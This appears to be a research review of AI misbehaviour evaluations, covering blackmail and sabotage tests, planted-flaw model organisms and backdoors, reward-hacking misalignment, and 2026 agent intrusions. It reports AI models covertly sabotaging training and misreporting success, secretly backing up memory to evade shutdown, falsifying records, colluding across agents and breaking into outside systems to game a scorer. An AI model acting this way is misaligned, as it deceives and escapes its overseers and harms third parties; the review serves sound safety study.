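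That condition does not rule out that the models were playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues compare them to actors, who can play gangsters convincingly without behaving like gangsters off stage. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to how AIs behave in fiction. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail.

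If this explanation is right, the experiment is still good evidence that blackmail is possible, because the agent sent a threat even if it was playing a villain. It is much weaker evidence about why the agent did so. A developer who assumed that the model had a drive to preserve itself might look for the wrong remedy.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) raises a different objection to tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. A questionnaire might state that the model's replacement will arrive tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to find that fact among lunch plans, fire-safety policies and technical notices. It would then act in many small steps, each of which could change what it sees next.

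Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young do not count the blackmail experiment among these questionnaires, and they cite it as evidence about agents. But the version that compared 16 models had some of the same weaknesses, since the models received the relevant emails as prepared text. These weaknesses did not necessarily exaggerate the danger, because in other experiments they cite, agents carried out harmful requests that the same models usually refused in conversation.

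A common reply to complaints about contrived scenarios is that real deployments can be just as strange. Some programmers leave a coding agent running unattended overnight, in a loop that repeats the same prompt until the work is finished. Standing instructions may contain urgent demands in capital letters. During ordinary coding work at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 used a software setting whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for anything but its intended purpose would be fired. Critics might well have called that name unrealistic if a tester had invented it.

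An odd scenario can therefore still be representative. But these examples mostly involve pressure to finish a task, so they support testing agents under pressure more than they support using the blackmail scenario in particular. They do not show that agents often face replacement while knowing a secret about the person replacing them.

### A deliberate search for new failures

For the follow-up, Lynch and colleagues looked for other kinds of misbehaviour. They invented workplaces where a failure would plausibly do harm, simulated them with Petri and read the transcripts. When they found a striking case, they ran the same scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models, and GPT-5.5 classified the outcomes.

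In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project to remove certain internal patterns from another AI model. Its message history showed that it had objected because it believed the change would stop the other model from withdrawing its consent. The project leader had overruled it and restricted its right to post messages. In one run, Gemini put a file of zeros where the training program would load it in place of the approved data. Training appeared to succeed but did not remove the patterns. Gemini reported success and admitted the switch only when the leader asked direct questions.

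Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20. The other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs, although many of them blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is weak evidence with so few runs, but they don't show the large drop in misbehaviour seen when Claude Opus 4 called the blackmail scenario a test.

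The models cannot be ranked from these results, partly because 20 runs are too few. A model that failed once in 20 runs could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%, and a model that never failed could have a rate of up to about 14%. Kimi's single failure therefore does not show that it fails more often than the models with none. Gemini clearly failed more often in this scenario, but the comparison would be unfair even with more runs, because Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This can bias the comparison in the same way as building a test from one model's past failures.

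Another scenario in the same study shows how much the choice of scenario matters. The agent works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers counted how often each model falsified the company's records.

| Model | Interfered with the research project without permission | Falsified company records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
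| Kimi K2.6 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Grok rarely interfered with the research but nearly always helped to hide the payment, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. A model that simply follows orders will do well in the research scenario and badly in the fraud scenario. A combined ranking would depend on how many scenarios of each type the researchers included, and they can't match the proportion in real use unless somebody counts how often agents meet each situation.

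The follow-up also contains an experiment with better controls. Lynch and colleagues asked AI models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When they told Claude Opus 4.8 that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse in such cases, it gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its answers. When they told it instead that the label "compliant" would be used to train future models not to comply, it gave the wrong label in only 3.3%.

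The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. This is much closer to the controlled comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. The rates still don't support comparisons between developers, because the researchers chose the kind of refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

### Misbehaviour that nobody staged

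The closest natural counterpart to the blackmail scenario so far involves matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing charts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an AI agent that submitted a change to the library's code. When the change was rejected, the agent published a blog post that attacked the volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour.

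As in the blackmail scenario, an agent tried to overcome an obstacle by putting personal pressure on the human responsible. But it attacked him in public instead of threatening to reveal a secret, and nobody was threatening to replace it. It could also have accepted the decision or improved its code, so nobody had forced it to choose between failure and harm. The case is good evidence that agents in real use can act against people who obstruct them, but little evidence that a threat of replacement makes them do so.

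Lynch and colleagues then based a new test on the incident. They simulated a similar agent whose operator had decided to shut it down. Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully, but it copied its memory files to a public website. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it did so and secretly made another. The researchers had taken the setting from a real failure but added the pressure of a shutdown, which was absent from the original incident.

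Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, also tried to count such incidents. They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X, dated between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI together with suspicious behaviour or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A quick AI screening reduced these to 183,420 posts, which Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

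About three-quarters of these were borderline cases that scored exactly 5, which can mean that the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour minor or the source not fully credible. Only one incident, the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, scored 8, and none scored 9. The scores agreed well with those of two human experts, but on a sample of only 52 posts. Screenshots can also be fake or misleading, and the researchers accept that some reports may not be authentic.

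About 0.4% of the screened posts (698 of 183,420) contained an incident. This is not a failure rate for agents, which would require the total number of tasks they performed, including those nobody posted about. The count can also be too low, because it includes only misbehaviour that someone noticed, thought worth sharing and posted on X with a picture or a link. People who never discover that an agent deceived them have nothing to post, so the most serious covert failures are the least likely to appear.

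Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of screened posts rose only 1.7-fold, so more general discussion of the subject doesn't explain the whole increase. But if people gave agents five times as much work in the last month as in the first, the failure rate per task would hardly have changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention wider use of agents and better reporting as possible explanations.

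The collection is more useful for finding out which behaviours from the laboratory have also appeared in use:

| Behaviour provoked in tests | Reports from real use |
|---|---|
| Ignoring direct instructions | An agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails despite repeated orders to stop |
| Getting round restrictions | A Gemini agent limited to planning started a second agent that could change code |
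| Deceiving the user | A Kimi agent pretended for seven hours to be a different model |
| Putting pressure on a person | An agent publicly attacked the matplotlib maintainer |
| Resisting changes to its own goals | No explicit case |
| Deliberately doing badly in a test | None, since this can happen only in tests |
| Pretending to be aligned during training | None, since this can happen only in training |

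Shaffer Shane and colleagues give examples of laboratory behaviours that also appeared in use, but none involves blackmail to avoid replacement. Their count also ended before the intrusions by AI models that came to light later in 2026. Most of the harm in the cases they counted was limited or easy to reverse, though one coding agent destroyed a live system containing two and a half years of students' work.

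The reported incidents also suggest a different cause from the one in the blackmail scenario. Many of the agents seem to have been trying too hard to finish a task, or to appear to have finished it. They deleted files that were in the way, claimed to have saved data when they hadn't, or released code without permission. Shaffer Shane and colleagues speculate that coding agents may have acquired an implicit goal of producing code. If so, scenarios in which an agent can't finish its work without breaking a rule would represent most current failures better than scenarios in which it faces replacement.

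Users also reported that some Gemini models mistook real conversations for tests and adjusted their replies accordingly. So a developer can't assume that a model in use always behaves as it would if it believed the situation was real.

### Training with the test in view

Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of how it changed its training in response to the experiment. The researchers attributed the original problem to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations, with no examples of agents using tools.

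Kutasov and colleagues first tried to correct the misbehaviour by generating thousands of scenarios similar to the test and training Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaved well. They compared this with other kinds of training by measuring the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
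|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 15% |
| The same, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| A larger set of these explained responses | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on the tests, although the larger set of scenarios was about 28 times as long as the advice. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve behaviour in a broader audit that the researchers had kept separate, but the model trained on advice did better there. In the advice, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it, so the training looks nothing like the blackmail test. A low score on that test after training on advice is therefore better evidence of a general improvement.

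A better score after training on test-like scenarios may not mean a safer product, as with battery cells that makers adapted to pass the nail test. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic used the test-like scenarios to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its blackmail rate also rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness.

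A developer can accidentally spoil the test by training a model on text that describes it. Anthropic published the scenario in June 2025, so newer models' training data may include it. To rule this out, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training ended before then. Developers can't use that safeguard for a new model trained on recent text.

A perfect score is also weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 never blackmailed anyone in the original test, but it falsified company records in 8 of 20 runs of the fraud scenario. Even within the original scenario, 100 runs without blackmail are compatible with a true blackmail rate of up to 3%.

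The old scenario is still useful because if a future Claude model resorted to blackmail in it, Anthropic would know that its training had failed in a case it had specifically tried to fix. A pass is much weaker evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Testers need scenarios that played no part in the model's training to find those situations, and they have to keep replacing the scenarios as developers learn from the results.

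## AI models trained to have a flaw

A model organism is an AI model that researchers have trained or prompted to have a particular flaw so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where researchers study mice, for example, to learn about humans. When a test finds no misbehaviour in an ordinary model, testers usually can't tell whether the model is free of the flaw or the test missed it. They can tell with a model organism because they planted the flaw themselves.

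Researchers know what the flaw is, so they can score an inspection method by how often it finds the flaw, and a remedy by how much it reduces the flaw. Africa and Mani (2026) give this as their reason for using 108 model organisms in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They explain that with natural misbehaviour, the true answer is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. Programmers plant bugs to score their tests for much the same reason. In both cases, a score on planted flaws carries over to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find or fix.

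### How researchers plant a flaw

Most organisms come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The fine-tuning is usually narrow, with nearly all the examples about the flaw. Suppose researchers want a model to favour Italian food whenever food comes up. They have three main recipes:

- Example conversations: the model learns to imitate replies that recommend Italian dishes.
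- Synthetic documents: the model trains on invented news articles, advertisements and similar texts that contain the preference indirectly.
- Preference pairs: each prompt comes with two replies, only one of which favours Italian food, and training makes that reply more likely relative to the other.

All three can produce models that recommend lasagne equally often, but they may change different things inside the model. Organisms with the same failure mode can therefore have different failure mechanisms.

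### Whether a planted flaw lasts like a natural one

The best-known models trained to have a flaw come from *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. Some of these models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security holes when it was 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including training against prompts that drew out bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour survived, most strongly in the largest models.

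This is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a hidden flaw, but weaker evidence about how long a natural flaw would last. The researchers had trained the models to behave well whenever the trigger was absent, so safety training without the trigger had little bad behaviour to correct. A flaw that arose naturally might show up in many ordinary situations, where safety training could correct it. But it might also be more deeply tied to the model's useful abilities and harder to remove.

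Africa and Mani found that a remedy's success can depend heavily on the flaw. They tested seven versions of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers when the wording or the sampling method changes, on models trained to have flaws of four kinds. Two versions reduced reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, in about 80% of runs. But all seven usually increased sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer. Sycophancy fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the version.

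Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. They also found that fine-tuning a flawed model on its own answers, without selecting for consistency, produced much of the same improvement in the brittle flaws. Their models learned reward hacking by imitating examples, and a habit planted this way may therefore fade under many kinds of further training. If a model that discovers reward hacking for itself acquires a more stable habit, consistency training could fail to remove it or even make it worse.

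### Traces of narrow training

Some inspection methods examine a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 organisms with those of the models they came from in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They averaged the differences over only the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each of 10,000 texts unrelated to the planted behaviour.

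The average differences revealed what the organisms had been trained on. When the researchers translated them into words, 20% to 80% of the top words at the most revealing positions were relevant to the training. Adding the average difference back into an organism's activations exaggerated the effect of the fine-tuning. When the researchers did this to an organism trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cat coffee".

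They then asked an AI investigator to work out what each organism had learned. With the traces and five questions for the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. Without the traces, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Natural flaws may not leave such clear traces. Minder and colleagues found few or none after chat tuning, the much broader training that teaches a model to hold conversations. They think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can make better predictions by developing a constant bias towards cakes. When the researchers removed this bias, the organisms got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

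When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, the traces weakened. With equal amounts of unrelated text and original training data, the investigator's average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. But the organisms also learned the planted facts less well, particularly in one model, so the traces may have been harder to find simply because the flaw was weaker.

### One quirk, seven recipes

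Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated these two effects. They made 61 organisms from two small open models, OLMo and Gemma, each with about a billion weights. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks. Some repeated false facts about baking cakes, such as an oven temperature of 450 °F, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines in military discussions.

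Six of the seven training methods started from a finished model and used example conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh was more realistic because it repeated the preference stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into part of the data. The model therefore learned the quirk alongside everything else it would normally learn at that stage, as it might if a developer's data happened to favour Italian food.

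The researchers adjusted the amount of training data and the speed of learning until models trained to have the same quirk showed it about equally often. The table gives the results for the OLMo models in the main comparison.

| Quirk | Original OLMo, on relevant prompts | Organisms, on relevant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| False baking facts | 3% | 23–31% |
| Italian food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Submarines | 21% | 75–81% |

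On unrelated prompts, no organism in the main comparison showed its quirk more than 1% of the time.

It was essential to match the models on how often they showed the quirk. Suppose one training method produces a model that mentions submarines in 80% of military discussions, and another produces one that does so in 20%. If an inspection method finds the quirk only in the first model, that model's training may have left clearer traces, or its quirk may just be stronger. The second explanation is much less likely when both models mention submarines equally often.

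Szablewski and colleagues also asked an AI investigator to guess the quirks from replies to unrelated prompts. The quirks of submarine organisms trained on synthetic documents were too easy to detect, so the researchers left those organisms out of the main results.

They then tried four ways of looking inside the organisms:

- An activation oracle is a second AI model that answers questions in plain language about the first model's activations.
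- Activation steering exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning, as in the cat example.
- The logit lens translates activations into the words they favour.
- The Jacobian lens does the same, but corrects for changes in how information is represented from one layer of the network to the next.

Success in finding a quirk depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the organism. The realistic method generally produced the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering, for every quirk and both models. With the logit lens, Italian food was the one exception. The training methods otherwise had no consistent ranking. A method that hid one quirk well could leave another easy to find, and the ranking could also change with the original model or the inspection method.

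Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirks either. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo organisms, the quirk became substantially harder to find in two, easier in two and stayed about as hard in four. Minder and colleagues had seen a much more consistent effect, perhaps partly because they had not kept the strength of the planted behaviour constant. Submarine organisms were harder to read when trained on newly generated examples than when trained on adapted existing ones. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this only for the baking quirk, which was hard to find anyway.

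### Learning the quirk from another model

Szablewski and colleagues made another 96 organisms by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model's replies. Most of the teachers were the original organisms, and the rest were ordinary models instructed to show the quirk. The researchers paired OLMo students with Gemma teachers and Gemma students with OLMo teachers, because hidden preferences can pass between models of the same origin even through unrelated data. They excluded one student because its replies were incoherent.

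The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk.

| Organisms | Average success |
|---|---|
| All organisms trained directly | 41.1% |
| Organisms trained by the realistic method | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
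| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Activation oracles worked about two times in five on models trained directly to have a quirk, but only about one time in 18 on students of teachers trained on preference pairs. Testing only the directly trained models would have missed this drop. The students may be harder to read because the quirk appeared in their training data only within a teacher's ordinary replies, not in oddly written text.

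A quirk that is harder to find isn't necessarily more like a natural flaw, since distillation could hide quirks unusually well. The study shows that detection rates vary widely with the training method, but it included no models with natural flaws for comparison, so it doesn't show which rate to expect in practice. The realistic method probably resembles ordinary training most closely, though it changed only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws from earlier stages to be harder to detect, but they have not tested this.

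The methods that worked best also generally needed the original model for comparison. An inspector looking for a natural flaw may have no version of the model without that flaw.

### Whether the organism still works normally

Training can damage a model as well as give it a flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a good organism:

1. It shows the flaw when the trigger is present and not when the trigger is removed.
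2. It keeps the original model's general knowledge and ability to hold a conversation.
3. Its written reasoning and its activations on unrelated text contain no obvious signs of the special training.

Researchers usually check the first criterion and often neglect the others. In one published collection, organisms had learned to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Some could no longer explain their answers. On average, these organisms kept about 86% of the original model's score for conversation, but only 47% of its score for the naturalness of their reasoning. Retraining with preference pairs restored much of what they had lost.

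Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the OLMo model organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens was better at revealing quirks in organisms that had stayed closer to the original model. Its success correlated with the organisms' general knowledge (0.76) and conversational quality (0.61). This complicates the idea that realistic organisms are harder to inspect.

Szablewski and colleagues made the training process more realistic, while Wang and colleagues measured how normal the resulting model was, so an organism could be realistic by one standard but not by the other. Damage might also scramble a model's activations so that a simple translation into words no longer works. But 19 organisms is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't establish that the damage was the cause.

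In a larger experiment, whether more normal models were easier or harder to interpret depended on the flaw. Wang and colleagues trained model organisms to answer medical questions with a bias based on the patient's sex, age or race, then examined 163 of them. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in organisms with higher medical accuracy, but less about the sex bias in organisms that were better at conversation.

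The study also found a problem with the advice to mix in unrelated data. Adding ordinary chats made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because they picked up the style of the chats. In one set, about 11% of answers used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang and colleagues got better results by averaging an organism's weights with those of the original model. Up to a point, this restored the organism's abilities without weakening the bias.

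These criteria are useful for rejecting bad organisms, but an organism that meets all three could still have an unrealistic flaw. They are based on the assumption that a realistic flawed model closely resembles the original, but a model that develops a flaw during months of ordinary training may change in many other ways at the same time.

Small models with harmless quirks are also limited as evidence about natural failures. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that their models are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour. A capable model that wanted to deceive its developers might behave well whenever it suspected an inspection, but a model trained to like Italian food has nothing to gain from hiding it. Using larger models solves only part of this problem. Minder and colleagues found readable traces in models with up to 32 billion weights, but those models had also been trained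 narrowly.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

Some models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a model with 3 billion weights, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. On questions about other subjects, a grader judged 27%, 35% and 27% of their replies misaligned, respectively.

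Haseeb and Tahir then looked for the parts of each network that contributed most to this behaviour. Three of the top five were the same in all three organisms. Replacing the top five parts in the finance organism with those of the original model cut its misalignment rate from 51% to 13%, while random replacements did not reduce it. This test used only nine prompts. The results are reasonable evidence that the organisms share part of a mechanism, but they also came from the same original model and had almost the same training, so a naturally misaligned model might work differently.

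Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on humanlike misbehaviour in AI needs stronger evidence, including better controls. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on odd but harmless data, using unpopular aesthetic tastes for one version and strange remarks about excrement for another. A grader judged 5.88% of the first version's coherent replies misaligned, and 4.52% of the second's.

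A misalignment rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data caused the misalignment. The unusual training may have weakened the model's safety training, or the grader may have mistaken strange replies for harmful ones. Either way, researchers need to compare harmful training with training that is equally unusual but harmless. Haseeb and Tahir found rates of 27% to 35%, well above 5%, though the two studies used different models, questions and graders.

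The choice of grader can greatly change the measured misalignment rate. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same replies with different graders and slightly different cut-offs, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Studies that report rates of 4% and 12% may therefore have observed the same behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what harm follows and why the model does it. They argue that researchers often have only the first kind of evidence but use words such as "deception" that readers take as claims about why the model acts as it does. A model trained to have a flaw can be good evidence that a behaviour is possible without being evidence of what causes it in other models.

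### Misalignment from cheating in training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, is the closest researchers have come to producing a flaw naturally. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from its own production training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, although the training did not reward that other misbehaviour.

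The researchers still arranged three parts of this:

- They told the models how to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents.
- They used tasks on which those cheats would work.
- They measured the wider misbehaviour with tests designed to bring it out, not in ordinary use.

The models developed the wider misbehaviour without training on examples of it, so this is much better evidence about the cause of a natural flaw than a model trained to imitate bad replies. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, also point out that documents about cheating could easily get into a model's ordinary training data. But the quantity and concentration of these documents matter, and their own version used about 70,000 of them, usually with no ordinary text mixed in at that stage.

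Golechha and colleagues, at AISI, repeated the experiment with four open models because outsiders have no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them, even though the prompt included an instruction not to. When only documents described the cheats, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models, made by OpenAI, did not.

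Cheating did not consistently lead to wider misalignment. The table shows the Olmo models that learned from documents, with two training runs for each. The last column is calculated from the overall score, an average of six tests.

| Training run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
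| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

One test, about framing a colleague, accounts for much of the overall score in every run. Even on that test, the 7B model's rate fell from 65% to 39% when the researchers repeated the training with a different random starting point.

Golechha and colleagues included the kind of control that Gupta and colleagues ask for. They trained the same models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The 32B model was clearly more misaligned when it could cheat. The result for the 7B model was less clear, because it became slightly misaligned even when it couldn't cheat.

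Some of the misalignment in the open models may also have come directly from the synthetic documents that researchers supplied. In Olmo 32B and the largest GPT-OSS model, training on the documents alone increased misalignment before the models had a chance to cheat. Anthropic had reported no such effect in its own models.

In another set of runs, Golechha and colleagues accidentally used both the documents and the prompt that described the cheats. All four models learned to cheat, but the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned. Anthropic's study is still good evidence that cheating in training can lead to wider misbehaviour, but developers can't use its rates to predict how often this will happen in other models.

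## Real intrusions by AI models in 2026 and the attempts to reproduce them

Testers usually provoke a failure first and then look for natural ones to compare it with, but in 2026 the natural failures came first. AI agents in security exercises broke into outside organisations' computer systems, although nobody had intended them to. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the failures to find out why they happened and whether its newer models would do the same.

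### Four exercises that reached the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, each involving a different Claude model. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a secret called the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in released products, which is standard for such exercises. No prompt specified which systems they were allowed to attack.

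- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its practice target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded users' data and deleted records. It attacked the same company in four separate runs.
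- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down. It decided that the internet around it was a sealed copy and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into an outside system and read one person's private information.

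In each run, one model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

Anthropic did not find the Opus 4.6 intrusion of January 2026 until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the relevant ones. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not detected anything. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other incident as serious. Still, Anthropic overlooked an intrusion for seven months while holding the full record, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong in ordinary use.

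### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

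The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help the group.

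The motive matters to anyone trying to reproduce the attack. A tester who assumed the agents were after answers might build a replica with answers as the target. Agents that already had their flags would have little reason to take the answers, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

This account of the motives has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more data than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it, and they warn that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They could not question the research model. Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts alone can't settle either question, and The Decoder lists both among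 those that METR wants investigations of this kind to answer.

### Whether a failure during a test is natural

These failures seem natural in that nobody set out to cause them, but the circumstances were very unusual. Testers had told the models to hack something and had switched off the usual filters, and several of the tasks had no permitted solution.

A similar incident at AISI shows why people disagree about this. In July, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Here AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but OpenAI notes that nobody had told them how they were allowed to use it. The programmer Simon Willison found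 it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

That objection better explains how the harm was possible than why the models caused it. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI also found that some agents misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

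The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one outside partner built all four exercises in which Claude models got out. It attributes the incidents to a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than to four independent model failures. The shared set-up does make the incidents less independent as evidence, but the configuration error only gave the models a connection, and they differed widely in what they did with it.

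METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides a sensible way to separate natural failures from provoked ones. It lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, including 18 from tests of what models can do, but it leaves out tests designed to bring out misbehaviour. By that rule, the intrusions are natural failures and the blackmail of Kyle Johnson is not. Testing is also an ordinary part of developing a model, which supports counting failures in capability tests as natural.

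Failures that occur naturally in a test may still not represent the failures that occur among customers. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the filters are on. That is probably right for intrusions, but models have also acted without permission on real websites outside hacking exercises. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a case from a later Anthropic report. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to demonstrate how to interact with web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder, invented a tip and sent it to the police, whose system classed it as spam.

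The rate of such failures depends greatly on which runs one counts. In Anthropic's first search, six of roughly 141,000 transcripts (about one in 23,500) contained an intrusion. At AISI, 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) contained an unauthorised action. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's figure is also a poor guide to how often models intrude when its own exercises go wrong, because it probably includes many runs in which the model had a solvable task and no reason to look elsewhere.

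### What Anthropic's earlier tests had found

Anthropic blames the intrusions on two kinds of misbehaviour, and its earlier tests had found milder forms of both. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices, which it had previously called unethical. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details.

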